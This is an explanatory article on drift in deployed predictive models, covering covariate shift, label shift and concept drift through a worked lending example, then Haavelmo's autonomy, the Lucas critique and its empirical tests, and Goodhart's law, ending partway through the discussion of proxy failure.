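# Do learned correlations survive change? Drift in deployed models and how to detect it

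## What can change after a model has learned from past data?

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that uses the known facts about a new case to forecast something unknown. Banks use such models to forecast whether a borrower will repay, email services to filter spam, and teaching software to estimate whether a pupil will get the next exercise right. The model uses statistical relations found in past data, and its owner applies them to later cases. Drift is a change over time in the cases a deployed model receives. Researchers use the terms distribution shift or dataset shift when they compare two datasets without reference to time.

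X usually stands for the inputs, the facts available when the forecast is made, and Y for the outcome, or label. The distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome for a given input, which common "supervised" models are trained to estimate, as Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, a study of teaching software.

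A hypothetical lender has records of 10,000 past applicants, all of whom received loans. The records show only whether each applicant had a stable job and whether they defaulted. Of the 8,000 with stable jobs, 400 (5%) defaulted, as did 400 (20%) of the 2,000 without. The lender's model consists of these two percentages. The default rate across all applicants was 8%.

Statisticians judge a model by its expected error, or risk. One common measure is the expected squared error, E[(f(X) − Y)²], where f(X) is the forecast, Y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and E denotes an average over the distribution. A forecast of 5% is off by 0.05 for the 95% who repay and by 0.95 for the 5% who default, so the average squared error is 0.0475. It is 0.16 for the riskier group and 0.070 for the whole pool of applicants. Even a perfect estimate of P(Y|X) leaves this much error, because a job record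 does not fully determine who will default.

Nobody can observe a model's expected error directly, so practitioners estimate it by averaging the error over a sample. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) explain in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that this average is a fair estimate of future error if the sample comes from the distribution the model will face, but a biased one if the inputs have since changed. (The average also tends to understate future error if the sample was used to fit the model, but that is the separate problem of overfitting.) In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey observes that standard methods assume the distribution stays the same between learning and use.

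### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting the distribution into factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, here the share of applicants with stable jobs. P(Y) is the overall frequency of each outcome, and P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs within each outcome, such as the share of defaulters who had stable jobs. Applicants who had a stable job and defaulted make up 4% of the total. We can calculate this by multiplying the share with stable jobs by their default rate (80% × 5%), or the share who defaulted by the fraction of them who had stable jobs (8% × 50%).

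The main types of shift differ in which factor changes. In covariate shift, P(X), the distribution of the inputs (or "covariates"), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the relation the model learned no longer holds.

Suppose the lender's overall default rate rises from 8% to 11%. Covariate shift could cause this if applicants with stable jobs fell from 80% to 60% of the total while the default rate in each group stayed the same (60% × 5% + 40% × 20% = 11%). Concept drift could cause it if the mix of applicants stayed the same but the default rates rose to 7.5% for those with stable jobs and 25% for the others (80% × 7.5% + 20% × 25% = 11%). Label shift can also produce the same total if defaulters become a larger share of applicants while the mix of jobs within each group, defaulters and repayers,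 stays the same.

| | Before | Covariate shift | Concept drift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with stable jobs | 80% | 60% | 80% | 79% |
| Default rate, stable jobs | 5% | 5% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| Default rate, other applicants | 20% | 20% | 25% | 26.2% |
| Defaulters who had stable jobs | 50% | 27% | 55% | 50% |
| Overall default rate | 8% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

A manager who sees only the bottom row cannot tell which of these changes happened, and the model's average error hardly helps. If the lender keeps using the old forecasts, the expected squared error rises from 0.070 to 0.0925 when stable jobs become rarer, and to 0.094 when both default rates go up. With fewer stable jobs, however, the forecasts of 5% and 20% remain correct, so a lender that charges each group enough interest to cover its forecast losses still breaks even on both. With higher default rates, the learned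 relation is no longer true, and the same lender undercharges both groups.

Label shift also makes it false, as the table shows, but the odds of default rise by the same factor, about 1.42, for every applicant. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), an experimental comparison of shift types, also lists P(Y|X) among the things that change under label shift. The label shift assumption suits problems where the outcome causes the inputs. For example, more patients have influenza during an influenza season, but the disease causes the same symptoms as before, so a cough is stronger evidence of influenza than it was in summer.

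These overlaps are unavoidable, since the factors must multiply to a single distribution. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, point out that a change in any one factor forces a change in at least one other. The definitions specify what stays fixed, and old data remains useful because of that fixed part. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* restricts its concept-shift experiments to cases where P(X) stays fixed, on the ground that the problem would otherwise be close to unlearnable.

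Concept drift can affect only some cases. If the default rate rose to 35% among applicants without stable jobs and stayed at 5% among those with them, the overall rate would again be 11%, and the model would still be right about the four in five applicants with stable jobs. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a new form of fraud, which changes the chance of fraud only for the transactions it involves.

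### One term, several meanings

Papers define "concept drift" differently. Webb and colleagues use the term for any change in P(X,Y), as does *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a widely used review. Under this broad definition, every column of the lender's table after the first is concept drift. Most definitions still take this form, according to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026). Writers who follow it often call a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) alone "virtual" drift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose AI models, uses the term only for changes in P(Y|X), and Lee and colleagues also require P(X) to stay the same.

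Other terms are also used inconsistently. Storkey uses "prior probability shift" for a change in P(Y), but Webb and colleagues record it as a common name for a change in P(Y|X). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, defines label shift as a change in the outcomes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. That describes the lender whose two default rates rose, which is a case of concept drift in the narrow sense. The term "concept drift" is best reserved for this narrow sense, a change in P(Y|X) with or without a change in P(X), because it covers the cases where the learned relation no longer holds.

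The type of change also depends on what the lender records. Suppose that people in stable jobs default at a rate of 2% if they have savings and 10% if they have none, and that 62.5% of them have savings, so their overall default rate is 5%. If the share with savings halves, the overall rate rises to 7.5%. For a lender that records savings, this is covariate shift, and its model still works. If the lender records only jobs, the same change is concept drift, even though applicants with the same job and savings are no riskier than before. Bayram and colleagues call such an unrecorded influence a hidden context. Barboza and colleagues point out more generally that changes with quite different causes can look alike in P(X,Y) and still need different responses.

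### How accuracy can fall while the relation holds

Covariate shift can change a model's average error even though the true P(Y|X) stays the same. In Storkey's example, a model forecasts lung cancer from smoking habits, and a smoking ban changes how many people smoke. The risk for a person with given habits stays the same, so the forecast for that person should not change. But the model only estimates that risk, and its average error also depends on the mix of smoking habits among the people it assesses.

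When the share of the lender's applicants with stable jobs falls to 60%, the expected squared error rises by about a third, even though both forecasts are still exactly right, because more applicants now belong to the group whose behaviour is harder to predict. If the share rose to 90% instead, the error would fall to about 0.059. Some shifts make no difference. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift as benign when the new cases lie far from the decision boundary, on the correct side.

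Thin data are a more serious problem. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 past applicants were self-employed and three of them defaulted. The estimated default rate is 15%, with a standard error of about eight percentage points. While the self-employed are one applicant in 500, a bad estimate for them costs the lender almost nothing. If they become a third of the applicants, it dominates the lender's results, even if the true risk of lending to them has not changed. If there were no self-employed applicants on record, the lender would have no data for estimating their risk. In mathematical terms, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states that where new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones, the old distribution leaves P(Y|X) arbitrary, so there is no definite answer to how far the relation has shifted there. A classifier trained only on photographs of dogs is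 in roughly this position when it is given drawings of them, an example of covariate shift from *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

A model may also be too simple to fit well across the whole range of inputs. Suppose the true default rate is 20% × d², where d is an applicant's debt divided by annual income, and past applicants are spread evenly between d = 0 and d = 1. The straight line that fits them best is 20% × (d − 1/6), which is never wrong by more than 3.3 percentage points within that range. For an applicant with d = 1.5, the line predicts a default rate of 27%, but the true rate is 45%. The true relationship between debt and default is unchanged, but the lender has used the line outside the range it was fitted to.

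How much a change in the inputs matters depends on whether the family of models that the analyst considers contains the true relation. If it does, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems, ordinary fitting on the old data alone, with no adjustment for the new inputs, is as good as any method can be. The remaining loss is inversely proportional to the number of old cases, and it is larger when forecasts for the new cases depend on features that the old cases pinned down poorly. If the family lacks the true relation, the model that fits best on the old inputs is generally not the best for the new ones. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that this holds for flexible models as well as straight lines, though they note that added flexibility usually brings a model closer to the true relation. Storkey argues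 that adjusting a simple model to the new inputs mainly saves computation, and that a rich enough model would not need the adjustment. Whether an analyst can rely on that argument depends on knowing that the model is rich enough, and the old data alone are poor evidence of that.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Drift can also be classified by how it unfolds over time. Webb and colleagues describe a data stream as a series of stable periods separated by intervals of change. They call drift sudden if the interval is shorter than a limit suited to the application, as in a stock market crash. Drift is gradual if the distribution changes only a little in any short span, as it may during a slow recession. It is recurring if a later stable period has the same distribution as an earlier one, as with the seasons. Lu and colleagues make a finer distinction. They use "gradual" only when the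 old and new distributions alternate until the new one takes over, and "incremental" when the distribution passes through intermediate states.

For the lender, a factory closure that removes a town's stable jobs in a week is sudden, the spread of short-term contracts over a decade is gradual, and holiday hiring that fills the December applications with temporary workers is recurring. Any of the types of shift can happen in any of these ways. Gradual change is harder to notice early. With 1,000 loans a month, a rise in the default rate from 8% to 11% over three years adds less than a tenth of a percentage point each month, while chance alone moves the monthly rate by almost a point either way. The pattern of change also affects whether old data are still useful. After a permanent change they may mislead, but if the change recurs, last December's records may be the best guide to next December.

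### Why more past data cannot settle the question

Even a long record would not guarantee the two default rates for the lender. An inference from observed cases to unobserved ones is called an inductive inference. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* repeats the stock example that bread has nourished people so far, so the next loaf will too. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify such inferences without circularity, because the claim that the future will resemble the past is itself inferred from past experience.

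In the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, the philosopher David Corfield uses a puzzle that Nelson Goodman devised in the 1950s to connect this problem to dataset shift. In the lender's case, one hypothesis is that the default rates are 5% and 20%. A rival hypothesis is that they are 5% and 20% until next January, and 7.5% and 25% from then on. Every loan on record fits both hypotheses equally well, and so would a million more loans from before January.

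Corfield also remarks that the date and place of an observation are inputs, which analysts normally leave out because they consider them irrelevant. If the lender included the date, every future applicant would fall outside the range of the training data, where past records do not determine P(Y|X). By leaving it out, the lender assumes that the date makes no difference. That assumption has to rest on background knowledge about what makes borrowers default and whether those causes are likely to stay the same.

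## Why might a correlation fail when a policy is based on it?

A lender that only forecasts defaults needs the causes of default to stay the same. Using a correlation to choose a policy adds a further problem, because the policy may itself change the causes behind the correlation. *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, by the economist Trygve Haavelmo (1944), illustrates this with a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. This correlation may be all the driver needs to keep to a chosen speed. But it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail if any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold after such a change, and an engineer could use them to work out the new speeds.

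### Autonomy

Haavelmo said that the throttle relation has very little autonomy. A relation is autonomous, or invariant, with respect to a stated class of changes if it keeps holding when those changes occur elsewhere in the system. Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. He imagined the set Ω of all structures an economy might conceivably have, where a structure is a full system of relations covering how people behave and what technology and institutions allow. Relation A holds in a subset ω_A of these structures, and A is more autonomous the larger ω_A is compared with Ω. Comparing their sizes requires judging how much weight each possible structure deserves, so nobody can calculate a degree of autonomy from past data alone.

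The lender's overall default rate of 8% has less autonomy than the rates for its two groups of applicants. The lender can derive the 8% from the share of applicants with stable jobs and the two groups' default rates. A change in any of these will normally alter the overall rate, whereas a change in the mix of applicants leaves the two group rates as they were. Haavelmo called a derived relation of this kind "confluent" and stated that it is never more autonomous than the relations behind it. One can count on the derived relation only in structures where all of those relations hold, and such structures are at most a part of the ones where any single relation holds. (Two changes may happen to cancel, as when safer applicants offset higher default rates, but nobody can rely on that.)

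Autonomy is also relative. For instance, the default rate for applicants with stable jobs depends on how many of them have savings. Haavelmo accepted that any system of relations might follow from a more basic one. In his view, finding relations autonomous enough for a given purpose was "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art".

A long record of stability does not show that a relationship is autonomous, because the record reflects only the changes that happened to occur. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a set of data is due to it. A factor that has barely moved has almost no factual influence, however large its potential influence. An analyst who drops it gets a simpler equation that fits just as well until the factor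 moves. Haavelmo thought that economists often simplified their theories this way and discarded the elements that would have explained later breaks.

He took the term and many of the ideas from Ragnar Frisch, whom he had assisted in Oslo. Frisch had set them out in a memorandum, *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1938), for a Cambridge conference on the statistical models of business cycles that Jan Tinbergen had built for the League of Nations. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) recounts Frisch's objection that Tinbergen had found only "coflux" relations, which have little autonomy. Frisch argued that to simulate a policy, an economist needs a system in which one equation can change while the others stay the same.

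### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, directed a similar argument at the large statistical models with which economists compared government policies. Such a model consists of equations for matters like household spending and business investment. In general form it is

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y describes the state of the economy, x includes policy variables such as tax rates, ε stands for random shocks, and θ is a set of fixed numbers that the economist estimates from past data. To compare two policies, the economist puts two different future paths of x into the same F, with the same θ. The comparison is meaningful only if θ does not depend on the policy. Lucas argued that it does:

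1. The equations reflect the decision rules of people and firms, such as how much of their income households spend.
2. The best decision rule depends on what people expect to happen, which includes what they expect the government to do.
3. A change of policy therefore changes the decision rules, and with them the equations.

In symbols, θ becomes θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that policy follows. A new policy affects the economy directly, through x, and indirectly, through θ. The argument applies to changes in the rule, not to every action taken under it. If a central bank has always raised interest rates when inflation picks up, people already allow for the next rise when they make plans.

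### A worked example

Suppose that output, measured in percentage points above or below its normal level, follows the equation

output = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Lucas gave a reason such a relation might hold. Sellers learn the price of their own product before they learn about prices in general. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller partly mistakes the rise for stronger demand for their own product and produces more. Sellers don't make this mistake when they expect the rise.

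Suppose also that inflation has varied unpredictably around 2% for decades, occasionally reaching 6%, and that people always expect 2%. An economist who fits a line to the record will find that output = 0.5 × inflation − 1. This line predicts output 2 points above normal at 6% inflation, so the government decides to keep inflation at 6% on average. Once people expect 6%, output returns to normal, because 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0.

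| Inflation | Output if people expect 2% | Output if people expect 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −2 |
| 4% | +1 | −1 |
| 6% | +2 | 0 |

The fitted line was correct for the old regime, when policy kept average inflation at 2%. In the years when inflation reached 6%, output was 2 points above normal, and a thousand more years of data under the same policy would have confirmed the line. Lucas stated that his objection did not depend on estimation errors. He compared the true relation before a policy change with the true relation after it.

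In the previous section's terms, the government planned for a covariate shift, a change in inflation alone, but its policy also caused concept drift. Expected inflation had a large potential influence on output, but it had no factual influence in the old data because it had never moved. The classic case of this mistake, according to *Lucas Critique* (Ljungqvist, 2018), is the belief that governments could exploit the Phillips curve, a fitted relation between inflation and unemployment, as a trade-off.

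How fast the gain in output disappears depends on how people learn. If inflation jumps to 6% without warning and expectations close half of the remaining gap each year, output is 2 points above normal in the first year, 1 point in the second and half a point in the third. The old line is therefore exactly right only in the first year. Lucas noted that the Phillips curves of his time had roughly forecast the start of the inflation then under way, but not the later shift in the curve. If the government announces the new policy and everyone believes it, output doesn't rise above normal even in the first year. If inflation later returns to 2% while people still expect 6%, output falls 2 points below normal.

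The slope of the line can change too. In Lucas's model it equals β × τ²/(σ² + τ²). Here τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected, and β measures how strongly sellers respond to a perceived rise in their own relative price. With β = 1 and equal variances, the slope is 0.5. If erratic policy triples σ², the slope falls to 0.25, because sellers now attribute more of any price rise to general inflation. So some policy changes alter even the equation that includes expected inflation, though it is more autonomous than the fitted line.

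### A policy can also work better than the model predicts

Lucas's argument does not imply that policies always disappoint. One of his examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how such credits affect investment, using a method that treated every credit as permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit, so that firms will bring purchases forward during a slump.

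The difference is easiest to see in a firm's cost of using a machine for one year. In Lucas's figures, capital costs the firm 14% a year and the machine loses 15% of its value. A machine bought for 100 therefore costs the firm 114 by the end of the year, when it is worth 85, so the year's use costs 29. A permanent 10% credit lowers both the purchase price and the year-end value by a tenth, which saves the firm 2.9.

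Now suppose the credit lasts one year at a time and then disappears for five years on average. In a year with the credit, the firm pays 90 for a machine that will be worth 85 when prices return to normal, and the year's use costs 17.6. In a year without the credit, a year's use costs 30.7, because the credit has a one-in-five chance of returning the next year and lowering the value of used machines. The difference is 13.1, about 4.5 times the saving from a permanent credit, and the effect on how much equipment firms want is larger by the same factor. Lucas thought a more realistic account of delays would reduce this ratio somewhat, but the true stimulus could still be several times the published estimates.

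He did not deny that the same models forecast well over a few quarters. He attributed part of this success to the forecasters, who regularly re-estimated their equations and adjusted the intercepts after a run of errors in one direction. These corrections keep a model close to a drifting θ without explaining why θ drifts. If θ drifts randomly in small steps, next quarter's forecast can be accurate even when the economist has no useful estimate of a policy's long-run effects.

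### How far the premises hold

Lucas's first premise is true of only some equations. Haavelmo divided economic relations into definitions (spending equals price times quantity), technical relations (how much a factory can make from given materials), and relations that describe people's decisions, and Lucas's critique applies to the last kind. The premise also fails for some relations outside economics, since the influenza virus causes coughs whatever patients expect the health service to do. It fits better wherever people can respond to a rule that affects them. Goodhart's law, a related claim about measures that become targets, applies in the same setting.

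For the correlation to fail, people must also notice the change of policy and care about it. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017), a history of the replies to Lucas, reports the French economist Edmond Malinvaud's argument that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly. People may also keep forecasting inflation from its recent values out of habit after policy changes. The critique does not require "rational expectations", meaning that people's expectations match the true probabilities, as Goutsmedt and colleagues point out, though Lucas assumed them and many critics rejected the assumption and the critique together. In the worked example, the fitted line still fails when people learn slowly and imperfectly, but it fails later.

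How much the equations change is harder to determine. Tinbergen and his fellow econometrician Jacob Marschak, both cited by Lucas, had described the problem in the 1950s but thought few policies alter the structure of an economy. The three steps of the argument are consistent with that view. If decision rules depend only slightly on expected policy, or if the new policy differs only slightly from the old one, the conclusion is true but makes little practical difference.

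Many of Lucas's opponents therefore accepted his logic but asked for evidence. Stanley Fischer wrote in 1983 that the critique's practical importance "should have been demonstrated rather than asserted". Lucas had already protested in a letter that there was "a mountain of evidence", but Fischer dismissed this as a set of examples.

### Tests on real changes of policy

A change in US monetary policy provided a good test of the critique. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed its operating procedures and tightened policy sharply. If the critique matters in practice, the relationships estimated from earlier data should have changed soon afterwards.

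Olivier Blanchard looked for such changes in 1984, as Goutsmedt and colleagues recount, by re-estimating equations from two large models as each later year's data arrived. The Phillips curve hardly moved, at least until 1982. Blanchard suggested that either people still formed expectations in the old way or expectations had little effect on wages. The relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did change, consistent with Lucas's argument. A plausible explanation for the difference is that bond traders have more reason than most people to study the central bank.

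Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched more broadly. They collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence in support of the critique. They also tested an equation for the demand for money in the United Kingdom for "super exogeneity", which means that the equation stayed the same even though the process behind its explanatory variables changed. The equation passed, and they cited numerous other studies with similar results.

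Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, compared models of the kind Lucas had criticised with models designed to meet his objection. They used quarterly US data from 1966 to 1997 and two equations, a Phillips curve for inflation and an "IS curve", which relates output to interest rates. The backward-looking versions make inflation and output depend only on past values. The forward-looking versions, which other economists had derived from theories of firms and households that plan ahead, make them depend on people's expectations for the next quarter. If modelling expectations explicitly meets Lucas's objection, the forward-looking equations should be more stable.

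Estrella and Fuhrer first checked that policy itself had changed, using an equation for how the Federal Reserve sets its interest rate in response to inflation and output. They considered three possible dates for a change: late 1979; late 1982, when the Federal Reserve returned to something like its earlier procedures; and 1987, when Alan Greenspan became chairman. When they fitted the equation to data up to 1979, its typical error rose from 0.77 percentage points in that period to 1.85 afterward. Formal tests gave some support for a break in 1979 but none for the other two dates. Estrella and Fuhrer kept those dates because they knew of real changes at those times.

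The backward-looking equations fitted far better, accounting for 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in output. By the same measure, the forward-looking equations did slightly worse than predicting the average for every quarter, although the measure is imperfectly suited to the method used to estimate them.

Estrella and Fuhrer found little instability in either kind when they tested one equation at a time. They then tested the equations together, which makes a change easier to detect. The table gives their p-values, the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed if the coefficients had not changed. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a change. The last row is for a variant in which shocks persist from one quarter to the next.

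| Model | Break in 1979 | Breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 | One break at an unknown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.002 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |

At the known dates, only the backward-looking model showed no significant change. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date from the data, they could reject stability for all three models, though much less decisively for the backward-looking one, where the strongest evidence was for a change in the second quarter of 1983. They concluded that there was "little evidence" of instability in backward-looking models. That conclusion fits the tests at known dates better than the others. Every model failed a further test that also required the central bank's equation to stay the same, but this adds little because a change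 in the bank's behaviour alone could produce that result.

The comparison shows that a model with explicit expectations is not automatically more stable. Estrella and Fuhrer had warned that such a model can be wrong about people's aims, their constraints or how they form expectations, and any of these errors can make it fail when policy changes. The forward-looking equations fitted badly from the start, so their failure is better evidence against those equations than against Lucas's argument. The success of the backward-looking model at the known dates is more of a challenge to Lucas, provided the test could have detected a change.

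### Could the tests have found a change?

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, used a simulated economy to examine the super exogeneity test and concluded that, in small samples, the test cannot detect whether the critique applies. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a specific weakness in the usual tests. They simulated an economy in which the central bank starts raising interest rates by 1.5 points instead of 0.4 for each point of inflation, while households' tastes and firms' technology stay the same. Each of the 20,000 simulations produced 82 quarters of data before the change and 61 after it, roughly the length of the US record. They then fitted backward-looking equations to each period and tested for a difference.

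A standard test detected a change in the inflation equation in 9% of the simulations and in the output equation in 3%. Such a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, so it was almost useless here. It failed because it assumes that the size of the errors stays constant, while the new policy also made the economy calmer. The typical error fell from 1.55 to 0.65 in the inflation equation and from 1.79 to 0.88 in the output equation. After a correction for this, the test detected the change in 45% of simulations for inflation and 17% for output. With 150 quarters in each period, the corrected test detected it in 78% for inflation but still only 12% for output.

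Lubik and Surico then tested US data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test again found no change in the equations for inflation and output, but the corrected test found a change in both. They estimated that the inflation equation changed in 1981 and the output equation in the second quarter of 1983, the same quarter that Estrella and Fuhrer had found when they did not fix the date in advance.

These results make the earlier failures to find instability much less convincing, but they are weaker evidence that monetary policy was the cause. Many economists attribute the calmer economy after the early 1980s at least partly to smaller outside shocks. Lubik and Surico preferred the policy explanation because, in their simulations, smaller shocks alone did not reproduce the shift to shorter bursts of inflation. They acknowledged that this inference depends on their model of the economy.

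### From past policies to new ones

Even a powerful test covers only policy changes that have already happened. Estrella and Fuhrer noted about their own results that a model that was stable through past shifts may still fail after a new kind of shift. The same follows from Haavelmo's distinction between persistence and autonomy.

In the worked example, suppose that unrelated disturbances move output by about one point in a typical quarter, independently of the quarter before. With 60 quarters on each side of a change, chance would produce a difference of about 0.18 points between the two averages. If the government raises average inflation from 2% to 2.5%, the line relating output to inflation drops by 0.25 points once people adjust, and a test would usually miss the drop. If the government raises inflation to 6% instead, the line drops by 2 points, which any reasonable test would detect.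 An economist who had seen only the smaller increase might report that the line was stable and recommend the larger increase.

This economist would not have noticed the problem from the forecasts, which would have stayed good. After the rise to 2.5%, the old line overpredicts output by a quarter of a point, which is hard to see among disturbances of a whole point. But that quarter of a point is the entire gain the government expected from the policy. A correlation can therefore remain useful for forecasting even when it is completely wrong about what a policy will achieve.

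Past success therefore cannot guarantee that a correlation will survive a policy based on it, and this part of Lucas's argument holds whatever the tests find. The size of any failure has to be measured, because it depends on how far the new policy departs from past ones and how strongly people respond to the difference. A small change that people largely ignore may do little harm. Lucas thought that economists could estimate such responses in advance only when the government follows a stable rule that people understand. He saw no way to forecast the effects of policies that a government improvises without explanation, because nobody can know what people will expect.

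## What happens when a measure becomes a target?

A government that trusts a correlation can make one of the correlated quantities its target. That quantity then serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the government cares about. In the 1970s, for example, central banks wanted to control inflation, so they set targets for the amount of money in the economy, which seemed easier to manage.

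### The monetary targets of the 1970s

Economists measure money with several totals called monetary aggregates. M1, a narrow aggregate, consists mainly of cash and current accounts, while M3, a broad one, also includes most other bank deposits. In 1970 Charles Goodhart and Andrew Crockett of the Bank of England studied whether money could predict output and prices. Their first results suggested a fairly stable relationship, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018).

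In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart writes that each central bank that adopted a monetary target tended to choose the aggregate that had so far tracked total money incomes most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdown, but Goodhart thought it remarkable that the relationships for the chosen aggregates seemed to have deteriorated most. At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" that, unlike the Lucas critique, rested on a few observations and no deeper analysis.

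The dates for Britain don't fit the simplest version of this story. Anthony Hotson, a junior economist at the Bank during the period of monetary targets, recounts in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010) that Britain published its first target in July 1976, a year after Goodhart's remark. West Germany had started in late 1974, and the United States, Switzerland and Canada in 1975. Most of these targets came too late to cause a breakdown that was visible by 1975, unless unpublished aims had the same effect. Hotson also disputes that a stable correlation lay behind the British target, because officials knew from the start that they had no statistical model of M3 good enough to guide policy.

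A 1971 reform better explains the British breakdown. Before it, the government capped bank lending and the main banks agreed among themselves what interest rates to offer. Goodhart (2014) explains in *Competition and Credit Control* that they therefore had no reason to bid for deposits. The reform abolished the caps and the cartel. Banks could now decide how much to lend and then attract large "wholesale" deposits to fund the loans. These deposits counted towards M3 but mostly not towards M1, so M3 came to depend on how much banks wanted to lend as well as on how much money their customers wanted to hold. In Haavelmo's terms, the gaps between interest rates had a large potential influence on M3 but almost no factual influence in the data from before the reform, because the cartel had kept them fixed for decades.

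Goodhart's Sydney paper was largely about this reform. In the reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of operating the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes his more careful statement that past relationships had "depended on the particular kind of policy aim pursued by the authorities". On this reading, a change in how the authorities exercised control was enough to break the relation, before anyone had set a target for M3.

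Other British equations lasted longer. Hotson reports that a colleague found reasonably stable relationships for M1 through the 1970s, and that the most robust equation predicted the demand for banknotes from consumer spending. The Bank used that equation only to plan how many notes to print. This contrast is only weak evidence for Goodhart's law, because M1 and banknotes were also less exposed to the reform. The targeted aggregates in other countries may have done badly partly because central banks had chosen those with the best past records, and the best of several records is usually due partly to luck.

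### Strathern's and Campbell's versions

Most people now know the law in the form that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in their glossary entry, *Goodhart's Law*, that the sentence referred to examination results. McIntyre (2000) points out that Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Strathern's version applies to any measure and drops Goodhart's qualification that regularities only "tend" to collapse.

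The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion, arguably before Goodhart. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator, such as crime figures or test scores, to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The law therefore covers damage to the process as well as to the indicator. If a school drills its pupils for an exam, the results become a poorer guide to what the pupils know, and the pupils may also learn less of what the exam leaves out.

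The people who set a target can also contribute to the problem. Goodhart observed in *Goodhart's law* that authorities want to show they have met their targets, so they may ignore manipulation they notice.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

These laws describe a result without identifying a single cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can separate a proxy from the goal behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

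The regressional mechanism operates whenever someone selects cases by an imperfect score. Suppose an employer gives job applicants a test. Each applicant's score U is their true ability V plus an error e, such as luck with the questions:

U = V + e

Suppose also that V and e are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The employer hires applicants who score 3. Ability and luck have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the score, and the expected ability of the people hired is 1.5. More generally,

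E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

If the errors had three times the variance of ability, a score of 3 would imply an expected ability of only 0.75.

An employer who expected the new staff to have an ability of 3 will be disappointed, even though they are much better than the average applicant, whose ability is 0. A score of 3 always implied an expected ability of 1.5. Hiring changed the mix of scores but not the relation between score and ability, so this is covariate shift without concept drift.

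The correlation is weaker within the selected group, at 0.37 among the 8% who score above 2 compared with 0.71 among all applicants, because the selected applicants' scores vary less. An employer who checks the test only against the performance of people already hired will therefore underrate it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism as the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure.

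The extremal mechanism appears when selection reaches cases unlike those where the relation was observed. One cause is a model that is too simple, like the straight line fitted to debt and default in the first section. Another is a measure that works differently at the extremes, such as a wind gauge that may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

The employer's test can fail in this way too. Suppose a clerical error adds 10 points to one score in 1,000, regardless of the applicant's ability. Such errors are too rare to matter among applicants who score 3. But fewer than one applicant in 100 million would score above 8 without the error, so almost everyone who scores above 8 does so because of it, and their expected ability is about 0.1. An employer who requires a score above 8 will therefore hire less able staff than one who accepts a score of 3.

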